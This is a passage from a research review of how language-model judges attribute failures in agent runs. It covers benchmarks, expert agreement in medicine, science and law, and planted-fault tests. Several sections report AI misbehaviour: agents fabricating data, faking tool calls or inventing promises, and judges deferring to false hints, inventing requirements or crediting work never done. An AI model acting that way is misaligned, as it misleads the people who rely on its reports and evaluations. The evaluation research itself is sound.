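When the models weren't given the answer, all three methods did worse than guessing at finding the step that caused the failure in the short runs. Naming the responsible agent was easier. Reading the whole log at once worked best for this, with an average accuracy of 53.5%, compared with about 32% for reading it step by step. Seeing the whole log probably helps a model compare the agents but makes it harder to find the exact step.

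Some of the weakness came from the prompts. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) numbered the steps in the log and added a short reminder of the annotators' guidelines. These changes raised GPT-4o's step accuracy on the long runs from 6% to 24% when it was given the right answer to the task.

### Results from 2026

The highest step accuracy on the whole dataset is now 52.7%, which Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Defa* for their system DeFA with the open model GLM-5.2. They list the task and the run as inputs, but not the right answer.

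DeFA first builds a graph that links each step to the later steps that used its content. For long runs, the model reads one segment at a time in full, along with summaries of the others. The model then lists suspicious steps and traces where each possible error came from and what it affected, producing a second graph of how errors spread. Finally, it compares the candidate steps by considering whether a correct action was feasible at each one and whether the run would have succeeded if the agent had taken it.

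The second graph contributes a lot to accuracy, which fell to 40.2% when Deng and colleagues kept the same candidate steps but removed the links between them from the final decision. DeFA's main benefit is precision. It came within three steps of the human label in 71.7% of runs, compared with 68.5% for the same model reading everything at once, but that model chose the exact step in only 17.9%. Three steps either way is a generous margin in a ten-step run. On runs of 33 to 130 steps, DeFA chose the exact step only 17.2% of the time.

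Newer models also do much better with a simple prompt. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as naming the step from the transcript alone. GPT-5.6 Terra was right on 52.4% of short runs and 35.7% of long ones, and Claude Opus 5 on 50.8% and 35.7%. These percentages fit a test on 63 short and 28 long runs, which would put Terra at about 47% overall. With so few runs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so it is unclear whether DeFA does better than a plain prompt to a stronger model.

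Zheng and colleagues mainly asked whether models that name the wrong step lack the necessary information or fail to use it. For each of seven small open models, they trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to recognise the failing step from the model's internal activations. On short runs, the probes found the right step 37% to 48% of the time. The best of three prompting methods found it 11% to 24% of the time, depending on the model.

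They conclude that the models encode more about the failure than their answers reveal. This is plausible, but the comparison favours the probes, which learned from labelled runs while the prompted models had no examples. A probe might partly learn where annotators tend to place the error, or which agent they tend to blame. Some further evidence comes from an experiment called grafting, which strengthens the connection between the parts of a model that attend to the failing step and the parts that write its answer. Grafting raised accuracy on short runs to between 22% and 38%, but it also used labelled runs to find those parts.

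**Training without step labels** does nearly as well. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses failed runs in which nobody has marked the mistake. Most steps in these runs are ordinary, so a small model's activations mainly show what ordinary steps look like. A step that fits these patterns poorly gets a high error score.

The highest score often lands too late, because a mistake can lead to failed tool calls and retries that look worse than the mistake itself. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call this downstream contamination. They correct for it by passing part of each step's score back to the earlier steps it depends on:

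$$\tilde S_i=S_i+\gamma\,\frac{\sum_{t>i}w_{i,t}\,S_t}{\sum_{t>i}w_{i,t}}$$

Here $S_i$ is the original score of step *i*, $w_{i,t}$ measures how much the model attends to step *i* when it processes step *t*, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. With Qwen3.5-9B, the correction raised accuracy on short runs from 39.2% to 47.6%. Accuracy on long runs was 34.5%. Both results were obtained without giving the model the right answer, and supplying it lowered accuracy on short runs to 43.4%.

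The method still needs some step labels. It uses labels from a fifth of the runs to choose its settings, including which patterns to use for the score. The choice of patterns matters, since using all of them gave only 12.2% on short runs before the correction.

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Li and colleagues, 2026) describes another method that needs no failed runs for training. It compares how likely an agent's words are under a model trained with reinforcement learning and under the version from before that training. It then attributes the failure to the step where the agent's words are least likely under the trained model relative to the earlier version. On the long runs, this method performed nearly as well as AgenTracer, a model trained specifically to find decisive errors.

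### One failure, several causes

An example from Deng and colleagues shows how the label depends on the definition. A team of agents has to count the films that two rankings have in common. At step 12, the web surfer retrieves a table in which *Demon Slayer* is tenth and *Wonder Woman 1984* eleventh. At step 16, an assistant compares the rankings but skips *Demon Slayer* and puts *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten. At step 19, the team answers five, but the correct count is six. DeFA links step 12 to step 16 and step 16 to step 19, and identifies step 16 as the cause of the failure, as the human annotators did.

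In this run, the table is correct and the error occurs at step 16. If the web surfer had instead left *Demon Slayer* out of the table, the error would have occurred at step 12. The assistant would have used the incomplete table at step 16, and the error would have become visible at step 19.

| Definition of the cause | Actual run | Film missing at step 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest step whose correction rescues the run | 16 | 12 |
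| Any step whose correction rescues the run | 16 or 19 | 12, or a later step if the agent could have checked another source |
| Every step that is wrong or rests on a mistake | 16 and 19 | 12, 16 and 19 |
| Step where the wrong answer appears | 19 | 19 |

Correcting step 19 would also have made the actual run succeed, since an agent that rechecked the table could have answered six. Step 16 is the answer only under the rule that the earliest step counts. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) handles such ties with fixed rules that attribute the failure to the step that introduced an error, rather than the steps that passed it on.

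Another approach, used in *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), is to have the agent redo a step and measure how much the outcomes change. But if the assistant misreads the table nine times out of ten, redoing step 16 would rescue at most a tenth of the runs, so the measured effect would be small even though the misreading caused the failure.

*ReplayRCA* (2026) avoids this by inserting a corrected action and letting the same agent continue. It compares the result with a placebo, which repeats the original action and lets the agent continue from there. If the agent succeeds in four of five attempts with the correction and one of five with the placebo, the correction accounts for three of the four successes. The method needs an environment that can be restored exactly, which rules out most live websites.

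Few labels have passed such a test. The Who&When experts only read the logs, as did the three models that voted on the labels in *ReCast*. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that no reader of a finished log, human or model, can tell what caused a failure from what merely happened alongside it.

But rerunning the agents doesn't always show which step caused a failure. When Ma and colleagues edited the suspected step and restarted the agents from there, they could confirm or refute only 30% to 60% of their hypotheses. They also found runs that any one of several edits could repair.

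### Do low scores reflect several defensible answers?

If a failure has several reasonable explanations, a judge can give one of them and still score zero. Ma and colleagues reviewed the 29 long Who&When runs on GAIA tasks and considered 14 of the labels uncertain. In nine of these runs, the agents had made several attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 matched 53% of the labels they considered certain and 7% of the uncertain ones.

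This supports the objection, but the reviewers found the problem by comparing the models' answers with the labels, so they may have been more inclined to doubt labels the models had missed. Even on the 15 certain cases, GPT-5 was wrong roughly half the time.

For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Claude read 88 Who&When runs that human annotators had already labelled, and looked for the first step that led towards each failure. It chose the same step as the annotators in 40 runs, an earlier step in 37 and a later one in 11. Most of the earlier choices are compatible with the human labels, because Claude often chose a wrong assumption in the plan, while the annotators had marked the step that acted on it. The later choices are harder to reconcile with the labels, because in most of those runs the agents had already repaired the mistake that the annotators marked.

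The same study found a more basic flaw in the labels. In 26 of the 58 long runs, a content filter stopped the orchestrator. In 25 of these, the surrounding program then produced a final answer that no agent had written. The labels attribute the failure to an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of the 25, so a judge that correctly identified the crash would usually score zero on these runs.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim, that earlier low scores came from flawed benchmarks and not from weak models. Three experts independently marked every step they thought contributed to the failure in 289 runs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16.2% were marked by all three and 56.1% by only one. These figures imply that when one expert marks a step, each of the other two also marks it only about 48% of the time.

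Models looked better when In and colleagues scored them on how well they ranked steps by how many experts had marked them. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on long runs, compared with 0.13 for random choice. That shows real ability, but we can't tell whether the models are as good as people without a human expert's score on the same scale.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) presents TraceElephant, a dataset of failed runs that allows the fairest comparison with people. Before any discussion, its experts agreed on the step with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64, and on the agent with 0.72. Two people would rarely choose the same step by chance in runs of 20 to 30 steps, so the experts probably chose the same one about two thirds of the time. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' method found the correct step in at most 42.6% and 30.4% of runs in the dataset's two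 parts. It used small models and left out the dataset's record of what each agent had seen, so a stronger judge might come closer to the experts. Because some runs are ambiguous, no judge should be expected to reach 100%, but ambiguity probably doesn't explain the whole gap between models and experts.

DeFA's step accuracy is 80.3% on runs with a planted error, where the position of the error is known. This also suggests that unclear labels lower the scores on Who&When, though planted errors may be easier to find.

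### What a misplaced label does to training

A developer might train an agent by keeping the steps before the decisive error as good examples and penalising the error itself. If a judge blames step 19 in the film example, the agent learns to imitate the misreading at step 16 and is penalised for reporting the count it was given. If the judge blames step 12, the agent is penalised for a correct search. A late label is probably worse for this kind of training, because it puts the real mistake among the good examples, while an early one mostly wastes good steps.

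On the longest Who&When runs, about five in six of DeFA's labels differ from the experts' choice. Some of those labels may be defensible, but too many differ for a developer to penalise a single step based on one label. It would be safer to restart the agent from several candidate steps and see which corrections help.

Knowing roughly which step caused a failure may be enough when the agent learns from a written explanation instead of a reward. Deng and colleagues used DeFA's diagnoses to revise written instructions for spreadsheet tasks. Accuracy on 100 new tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with an existing system's diagnoses, in all four combinations of model and starting instructions. The two systems differed in their explanations as well as in the steps they identified, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from finding the right step.

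## Work that needs specialist knowledge

Most of the comparisons so far measure models against people whom researchers call experts or trained annotators. These people's knowledge limits what a high agreement score can prove.

| | Who gave the labels | What they labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Computer science graduates with at least a year's experience of language models | Steps in research, tool-calling and customer-service runs |
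| Wang and colleagues | Graduates with at least six months' experience of annotating computer use | Steps in desktop tasks |
| *OSReward* | Six computer science graduate students, with three experienced researchers to settle disputes | Whole runs by computer-use agents |
| *ClawTrack* | Three professionals with at least three years' experience in software engineering, data analysis or compliance auditing | Steps in eight fields, including finance and law |

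The first three groups suit their tasks. Anyone who knows the software can see whether a click created a slide, and OSReward's annotators tried out the apps before labelling anything. But to judge an agent that reads a patient's file or a contract, an annotator has to know what a competent professional would have done at that point. If the annotator and the judge both lack that knowledge, they can agree because they make the same mistakes.

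ClawTrack comes closer to professional judgement, and its judge agreed with the three professionals almost as well as they agreed with each other. But the professionals scored only 50 steps, about six per field, and each scored all 50, so a software engineer also scored the legal steps. Some of the legal tasks require little legal knowledge. In one, the agent has to delete every to-do item with "Test" in its title, and the main requirement is that it lists the items and asks for confirmation first. The professionals and the judge also used the same task-specific rubrics, so their agreement doesn't show that a lawyer would have written the same ones.

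### Doctors and the steps of medical reasoning

Medicine has the most comparisons of models with specialists, but many of them concern final answers. In HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, a model grades replies in health conversations against criteria written by physicians. OpenAI found that this grader did about as well as a typical physician. The grader only had to decide whether a finished reply met a given criterion, so the result is little evidence of how well a model can assess each step without such criteria.

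Kohli, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*, tested how well models label reasoning steps. A small model recommended what to do next in 40 real cases in children's urology and explained its reasoning. Two physicians, one a specialist with more than 25 years' experience, labelled the 305 steps of these explanations as correct, incorrect, hedged or partly true. Only steps labelled correct counted as good. Eight models then judged the same steps and the steps of olympiad-level mathematics solutions. The table shows results for five of these models.

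| Judge | Bad steps rejected, mathematics | Bad steps rejected, medicine | Good steps accepted, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 86% | 43% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46% | 41% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 70% | 28% | 93% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 53% | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen3-30B | 31% | 4% | 96% |

The percentages imply that the physicians accepted 160 of the 305 steps and flagged 145. Claude Sonnet 4.6 therefore matched them on 203 steps (67%), with a kappa of about 0.31. A judge that accepted every step would match them on 160 (52%), and Qwen3-30B matched them on 159.

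One of the cases shows why these errors are hard to see. The patient had a mild varicocele (enlarged veins in the scrotum) and a narrowed urinary opening. The model's output mentioned both and recommended reassurance without further imaging. The facts were right, and a computer science graduate would probably have accepted most of the explanation, but the physician wanted an assessment of the urine stream, a voiding diary, follow-up imaging and possibly surgery to widen the opening.

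These results don't show how well a strong judge would do, because none of the eight models was its developer's best. The judges also had to decide only whether each step was correct, whereas hedged or partly true steps counted as bad in the physicians' labels. Some of the gap may therefore come from this difference in definition rather than from a lack of medical knowledge.

Kohli and colleagues propose using the same models only to decide whether one statement supports another. A program then checks whether each step traces back to the facts of the case. With GPT-OSS-120B, this raised their main score, the harmonic mean of the two accuracy rates, from 0.34 to 0.58. But balanced accuracy stayed at 58%, because the method rejected more bad steps but also far more good ones. It tests whether an explanation is coherent, so it can accept one that is medically wrong.

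Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedPRMBench*, worked on a much larger scale, with 86 physicians from Chinese hospitals. Models inserted errors into correct medical reasoning, for instance by removing a safety check or inventing a test result, and the physicians reviewed the resulting labels. On 5,763 steps that received a second independent annotation, physicians agreed 84.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.69. The best of 20 prompted judges, GPT-5.4, reached a macro-F1 of 75.4%. To compare the two figures, we can use the fact that two annotators who flag the same share of steps have a macro-F1 of

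$$\frac{1+\kappa}{2}=\frac{1+0.69}{2}\approx0.845$$

A second physician would score about 84.5%, nine points more than GPT-5.4. This estimate is approximate because the physicians' figure covers only part of the data and measures their agreement with each other rather than with the final labels.

The true gap may be wider because of how Zheng and colleagues filtered the data. They accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three models supported it, and dropped 1,600 of 14,982 cases as a result. Some of the rejected corrections were probably mistakes, but in others the doctor may have noticed something the models missed, and those cases are the most useful for testing medical knowledge.

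Zheng and colleagues also trained a small model on the reviewed labels. It detected 97.5% of the steps with altered numbers, but only 69% of those missing a safety check and 53% of those missing a prerequisite. Detecting an omission requires knowledge of what should have been there, whereas an altered number is visible in the text.

**Agreement is higher when the question needs less medical judgement.** *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used GPT-5.1 judges to extract diagnoses from texts and note whether a model had repeated a clinician's suggestion. An experienced clinician checked their work, and each judge had an F1 of at least 0.97. A careful reader without medical training could have done much of this work.

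In *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026), a language model judge and one medical student agreed on 84.8% of 355 reasoning steps, with a kappa of 0.709. One of the two criteria was how well a step matched a reference.

In *Med-Agentic* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash wrote reasoning records to train a medical imaging agent, and clinicians judged 186 of 200 to be "faithful and forward-looking". The phrase means that the reasoning could plausibly have come before the diagnosis, without hints of hindsight, but not that every step was medically sound.

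### Scientists and the steps of research agents

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, studied agents that worked on problems such as identifying an unknown molecule or planning a chemical synthesis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled steps by their role in the research, for example as a hypothesis, a test or a piece of evidence, and drew links between them. Three domain experts reviewed these labels for 25 runs. They agreed with the model on 95.7% of labels and with each other on 92.6%. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the model performs within the range of human experts.

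That conclusion is too strong because the experts were approving or rejecting labels the model had already written. Suppose one reviewer rejects 10% of the labels and another rejects a different 2%. On average they accept 94%, but they agree with each other on only 88%. The model agrees with the reviewers more often than they agree with each other simply because they reject different labels.

The published percentages imply that one expert rejected 56 of 433 links and another rejected only one, which wasn't among the 56. The experts' overall kappa was 0.067. Ríos-García and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the rarity of rejections and prefer an adjusted kappa of 0.853. With two labels, however, the adjusted kappa is twice the raw agreement minus one, so it adds no information about whether the experts recognise the same mistakes.

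The same project contains a more useful set of labels. Two experts marked the agents' steps in 773 runs for good behaviour, such as planning and validation, and for failures, such as hallucinations and unnecessary tool use. Only one expert labelled each run, but the labels could serve as a first test for a judge.

Research on AI itself provides a cleaner comparison between steps and results. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, had agents work out what individual parts of a small neural network do. An agent observes a part, forms a hypothesis, plans an experiment to test it and describes the part's role. Two computer science graduate students with machine-learning experience, which is relevant training for this field, independently rated the agents' work.

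The students agreed closely on whether the final description was right (kappa 0.802) but much less on whether the planned experiment would test the hypothesis (0.460). The model judges followed the same pattern, with kappas of 0.753 and 0.481 against the students' combined ratings. Matching people is therefore a low standard for plans. On a smaller set of 68 plans, the students' kappa was only 0.37.

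The students could compare a description with the known correct role, but they had no correct plan to compare a plan with, so the difference isn't purely one between steps and results. In one example, an agent guessed that a component detects spam by combining information from earlier words. The agent's experiment tested the component's effect on spam words but not whether it combined information. Whether this plan is partly sound or unsound is a matter of judgement. Khan and colleagues decided against using model ratings of plans as an official measure.

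### Lawyers and whole mediations

*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared models with legal experts on complete cases rather than individual steps. Language models played the mediator and the parties in simulations based on real Chinese civil disputes. Nine experts who had passed the national legal qualification exam rated the results, with three experts and 50 cases for each measure. The table gives Cohen's kappa.

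| | Parties' satisfaction | Consensus reached | Risk of a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 0.344 | 0.529 | 0.613 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with experts | 0.358 | 0.519 | 0.672 |
| GPT-4o with experts | 0.302 | 0.533 | 0.704 |
| GLM-4-Plus with experts | 0.229 | 0.541 | 0.681 |

The models seem to match the experts on consensus and beat them on the risk of a lawsuit. But the comparison probably favours the models, because Chen and colleagues scored them against the majority vote of three experts and scored each expert against individual colleagues. With 50 cases, a difference of 0.1 could also be due to chance.

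The experts agreed least about satisfaction, probably because legal training doesn't help much with guessing how a simulated party feels, so recruiting better-qualified lawyers might not improve these labels. The experts agreed more about the risk of a lawsuit, where legal experience is more relevant.

A model can also give accurate overall ratings without the knowledge needed to check single steps. When DeepSeek-V3 acted as mediator, it named only 30% of the legal provisions that experts had listed for the disputes, and 36% with a legal search tool. Some of the other provisions it cited may have been valid. But a model that misses most of the provisions experts listed is probably unreliable for judging whether an agent has cited the right law, even if it predicts lawsuits well.

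### Why a model and a specialist disagree

Suppose a judge accepts the recommendation of reassurance in the urology case and the physician rejects it. The judge may not know that a narrowed urinary opening calls for further assessment. Or the physician's view may be one of several defensible ones, and a second urologist might have sided with the judge. Or the judge may have been instructed to check only whether each statement is correct, when the problem is what the explanation leaves out. All three lower kappa in the same way, but they need different remedies.

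If a judge disagrees with experts because it lacks knowledge, agreement should rise when it receives the relevant facts. *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a judge that gets a list of reasoning steps written by medical experts and checks whether the model's explanation supports each one. This turns a medical question into one of reading comprehension. In the urology case, a list that included the voiding diary would have exposed the omission. However, the judge goes through the experts' steps rather than the agent's, so it can overlook a harmful step that the agent added.

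Only a second specialist who labels the same steps independently can reveal differences among experts. Giving the judge more knowledge won't help if specialists with the same knowledge disagree, as Khan and colleagues' students did about plans. For such steps, recording how many experts accepted the step is more accurate than treating one expert's answer as the truth.

A model's labels may differ from experts' because its instructions leave out criteria the experts use. This can be tested by changing the instructions and keeping the model. In a study by Ríos-García and colleagues, two experts repeatedly revised the annotation prompts on 50 runs. Agreement between the experts and the model rose from 89.3% to 95.7%, although the model stayed the same. Specialists often can't list in advance everything they look for, so it helps to ask them for a reason each time they reject a label and to add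 the recurring reasons to the prompt.

It makes sense to get the second specialist's labels first, because they show how much agreement is possible. The developer can then give the judge the same instructions as the specialists, and after that the same reference material. Any remaining disagreement probably reflects a weakness of the model.

### What "expert-level" labelling would require

So far, few studies have had specialists check step labels directly, and each of those above is limited. The two large medical comparisons use written explanations rather than runs in which an agent orders a test, reads the result and acts on it. Khan and colleagues studied real agents, but asked their judges about only one kind of step. The scientists who reviewed Claude's labels mainly checked the type of each step rather than its quality.

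A claim that a model labels steps at expert level should name the experts' profession and the question they were asked. The results on AgentProcessBench support a claim about matching computer science graduates on tool use and web research, but not one about matching doctors on treatment decisions. To support a claim about doctors, at least two doctors from the relevant specialty would have to label steps from real agent runs before seeing the model's labels, with instructions to count omissions as errors.

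Without such a test, a developer can still defend using model-written labels for points that any careful reader could verify, such as whether the agent copied a blood value correctly. Labels on whether a treatment step was sound are much riskier, because the judges in Kohli and colleagues' study erred mostly by accepting steps they should have rejected. Of the 230 steps that Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted, the physicians had flagged 86. If a developer had kept all 230 as good training examples, more than a third would have been steps that a physician wouldn't trust.

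## Tests with planted errors and misleading cues

Specialists are hard to recruit, and they often disagree about which steps are wrong. A developer can avoid both problems by planting an error in one step of a correct run, then giving the judge the altered run and the original separately. Nobody has to decide which run is faulty, because the developer made the error. Software engineers have checked their tests this way since the 1970s, by adding bugs to a program and counting how many the tests catch.

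### Six faults at a refund desk

*trajectory-judge* applies this design to 400 runs at a simulated customer-support desk. A fixed script produces the correct runs by verifying the customer, looking up the order, reading the refund policy for the item, checking eligibility, issuing the refund or passing the case on, and replying. A second program changes one of these actions and replays the run so the tool results reflect the change. The desk doesn't block mistakes. Like a real payment system, it will refund an order even if the agent never checked eligibility.

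Of the 400 runs, 100 are clean and 300 contain one fault each, with 50 runs for each of six fault types. The two main judges both use Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model. One gets only the request and the agent's final reply, while the other gets every step and an instruction to check each one against the shop's procedure. The table shows how often each judge flagged a run as faulty.

| Planted fault | Final reply | Reply-only judge | Step-checking judge |
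|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | Unchanged | 34% | 100% |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | Unchanged | 34% | 100% |
| Issues the refund without checking eligibility | Unchanged | 74% | 100% |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | Unchanged | 76% | 100% |
| Stops before finishing the task | Changed | 100% | 96% |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Changed | 50% | 18% |
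| None (clean run) | | 33% | 0% |

The first four faults leave the reply unchanged from the original run, so the reply-only judge cannot detect them. It still flagged 34% to 76% of them, depending on the fault, but it flagged the original runs just as often. Among clean runs, it flagged 13 of the 17 with a full refund but none of the 50 in which the agent rightly refused because the return was too late, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. The two faults it flagged most often, at 74% and 76%, occur only in refund cases.

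The step-checking judge flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs. It also named the right step for every fault that was an action the agent had taken.

A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, got the same step-checking instructions and flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one. It would rank first by the share of faults found, at 99%. It also named the right step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged. The model could apparently pick out the most suspicious step in a run but not determine whether the run contained an error. It might therefore help locate an error in a run already known to have failed, but it would be useless for filtering.

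### The paired measure

*trajectory-judge* corrects for a judge's general suspicion by comparing each altered run with its own original:

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f_i-o_i\right)$$

Here $f_i$ is 1 if the judge flags altered run *i* and 0 if it doesn't, $o_i$ is defined the same way for the original version of that run, and $n$ is the number of pairs. The result is the flag rate on altered runs minus the flag rate on their originals. Each row of this table covers 50 pairs.

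| Judge and fault | Altered runs flagged | Originals flagged | Paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply-only, repeated lookup | 34% | 34% | 0 points |
| Reply-only, invented promise | 50% | 34% | 16 points |
| Step-checking, repeated lookup | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| Step-checking, invented promise | 18% | 0% | 18 points |
| 8B model, invented product | 94% | 100% | −6 points |

The quantity $J$, introduced earlier for comparing judges, is the share of bad steps a judge flags minus the share of good steps it flags. The paired measure also subtracts false alarms but counts them only on the matched originals, which can change the result a lot. For refunds without an eligibility check, the reply-only judge flagged 74% of the faulty runs and 33% of all clean runs. Subtracting one from the other gives 41 points of detection for a fault the judge couldn't see. The paired measure gives zero,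 because the judge flagged the matched originals as often as the faulty runs.

The paired measure was also more stable. When *trajectory-judge* repeated the test with a newer version of the software that runs the model, the reply-only judge flagged only 20% to 26% of cases with any of the four faults that leave the reply unchanged, but the paired difference was still zero.

### Seeing the steps is not enough

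The two judges differed in their instructions as well as in what they could see. To separate these effects, *trajectory-judge* gave the 14B model every step but told it to flag a run only if the reply gave a reason to. The model still flagged all 100 refunds that skipped the eligibility check or paid the wrong amount, but only 32 of the 50 requests for an invented product and 6 of the 50 repeated lookups. The instruction to check each step therefore mattered most for faults that did not harm the outcome, which only a step label can record.

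The step-checking judge missed most invented promises, whatever its instructions. In one run, the agent's reply ends with "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although the run contains no subscription. The judge checked all six steps and concluded with 92% confidence that the agent had followed the procedure. It missed 41 of the 50 invented promises, and in at least 11 of those cases its reasoning mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it.

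The judge's 18% catch rate is weak evidence of its general ability, because the program chose each promise from only four sentences. The judge caught the promise about an apology voucher all 8 times, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs combined.

*trajectory-judge* includes a simple baseline program with eight rules, such as "no refund without an eligibility check". The program caught every fault of four types, raised no false alarms and cost nothing to run. It missed every repeated lookup and every invented promise. The step-checking judge caught the repeated lookups. A developer could combine the program with the judge, but would probably still need a separate check that the tool results support each claim in the reply.

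### How far results on planted faults carry over

A judge that sees only the request and the reply can't detect a fault that changes neither, however capable the model is. The other findings come from two small models in one simulated shop, and stronger models would probably do better.

A hundred clean runs are also too few to show that false alarms are rare. Even with no false alarms in 100 runs, the true rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of an agent's runs were faulty, only 55% of the flagged runs would be faulty.

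A more serious concern is that planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. In *trajectory-judge*, the 14B model acted as the agent in 60 refund cases. The rule program and a check of the outcome found 13 faulty runs, all of which stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of these, compared with 44 of the 50 planted early stops in the same series of tests. In the 7 it missed, the agent looked up the order and then sent an answer that read as if it had resolved the case. The planted version always ends with a message that the agent is still looking into the matter, which is much easier to recognise.

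Planted faults are therefore better for ruling judges out than for approving them. A judge that misses an obvious planted fault, or flags the original just as often, is unlikely to do well on real runs, but one that catches every planted fault may still miss the faults an agent makes on its own.

### Padded and corrupted runs

A judge should also ignore changes that only make a run longer. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) proposes nine ways to damage or pad an agent's run. They include changing a value that the agent passes to a tool, inserting a call to a tool that doesn't exist, removing a middle step, cutting the run off halfway and repeating steps to make it longer. The judge then chooses between the altered run and the original.

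So far, KC has published results only for written answers. Qwen2.5-7B compared original answers with damaged ones in four languages, seeing each pair in both orders. It preferred the original 82% of the time in English and 66% in Swahili. When the damaged answer was longer because it repeated sentences, the model preferred it in 3 of 40 English comparisons (7.5%) and 10 of 40 Hindi ones (25%). The comparisons in each language were based on ten answers, so the difference between the languages could be partly chance.

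The order of the answers mattered more than their length. The judge gave the same verdict in both orders for only 63% of English pairs and 48% of Swahili pairs. This sensitivity to order is a problem for methods that compare two possible actions, but not for a judge that labels one step at a time.

Anyone who uses KC's changes on agents should check that each one makes the run worse, because removing a redundant step, for example, could improve it. A change can also make the record contradict itself. If a tester changes "Paris" to "siraP" in a weather request but keeps the original forecast, the judge may react to the mismatch rather than the wrong city. *trajectory-judge* avoids such contradictions by replaying the run after each change.

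### A false hint from an expert

*Grounded but Not Immune* adds a misleading sentence to the judge's instructions and leaves the agent's run unchanged. The four judges, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to decide whether an agent had completed its task. They could first run code, query databases and open files. Automatic checks provided the correct verdicts.

Each judge first assessed a run three times without a hint, and the majority counted as its verdict. It then assessed the run three more times after reading that a domain expert had confidently reached the opposite conclusion. This hint turned some correct verdicts into wrong ones in every combination of judge and dataset, and up to 40% of them in the worst case. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run reversed about one correct verdict in ten.

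In one run, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. Without the hint, the judge confirmed that all 200 were there and marked the run as passed with 99% confidence. With the hint, it again found all 200 records and noted that the evidence pointed to success, but it deferred to the expert and marked the run as failed.

Three language models, one of them Opus 4.7 itself, sorted the reversed verdicts by cause. For the two Claude judges, 67% to 75% of the reversals were cases like this one, in which the judge reached the right conclusion and then overrode it. The two open models' reversals had a more even mix of causes. In some cases the judge invented a requirement, such as that an agent's text-editing macros had to be "meaningful" when the task required only three different ones.

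In other cases, the judge stopped looking too soon. One agent had to analyse a company database but instead made up a table of 12 employees. A judge without a hint looked further, found about 300,000 employees in the real table, and rated the task 25% complete. A judge that had read that the work was complete stopped at the 12 rows and rated it 95% complete.

For the Claude judges, verdicts that took more investigation were more likely to change. The correlations are weak (0.21 and 0.23) and don't show that investigating caused the changes, since difficult runs probably take longer to check and leave more room for doubt. But they suggest that telling a judge to investigate more won't solve the problem.

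On four of the five datasets, false hints of failure did more damage than false hints of success. Confident assertions influenced the judge more than requests to check something. A human expert's opinion had more effect than an earlier model's, although both influenced the judge. A hint inserted in the middle of the agent's run had about half the effect of one in the judge's instructions.

**A warning in the prompt prevents some wrong reversals but also some corrections.** When Sonnet 4.6 was the judge, the hint reversed 18% of its correct verdicts without the warning, and 5% when one sentence in the prompt told it not to defer to earlier verdicts. The warning also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that the hint corrected, from 30% to 12%. This drop matters less than it seems, because the hint always contradicted the judge's first verdict and so gave away the right answer whenever that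 verdict was wrong. According to *Grounded but Not Immune*, only about a third of these corrections came from a better investigation.

These experiments concern verdicts on whole runs, but they suggest fairly clearly that a developer who uses a cheap model to flag suspicious steps should not show those flags to the stronger model that makes the final decision. Withholding the run's outcome, as Fan and colleagues did, guards against a similar effect. Agents often announce in the middle of a run that they have succeeded, and the warning sentence is most useful for cues like this, which cannot be removed.

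### Credit for work that never happened

Tests with planted cues show that a judge can go wrong, but not how often it does in ordinary use. *OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea. Liu and colleagues ran 42 models on 233 tasks, and a judge, Qwen3.5-VL-Plus, scored 4,096 of the runs, in some cases together with automatic checks. Simple rules picked out 182 positive scores for runs with little sign of real work, such as those with no tool call or no saved file. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed each score and found 143 unsupported, and Liu and colleagues sorted those by cause.

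| Why the score was unsupported | Agents run locally | Agents run through a company's service |
|---|---|---|
| The agent repeated itself until it ran out of room | 86 | 0 |
| The judge mistook the reference answer for the agent's | 12 | 14 |
| The agent wrote text that only looked like a tool call | 20 | 0 |
| The output was incomplete or malformed | 5 | 2 |
| The agent ran out of time | 1 | 3 |
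| Total | 124 | 19 |

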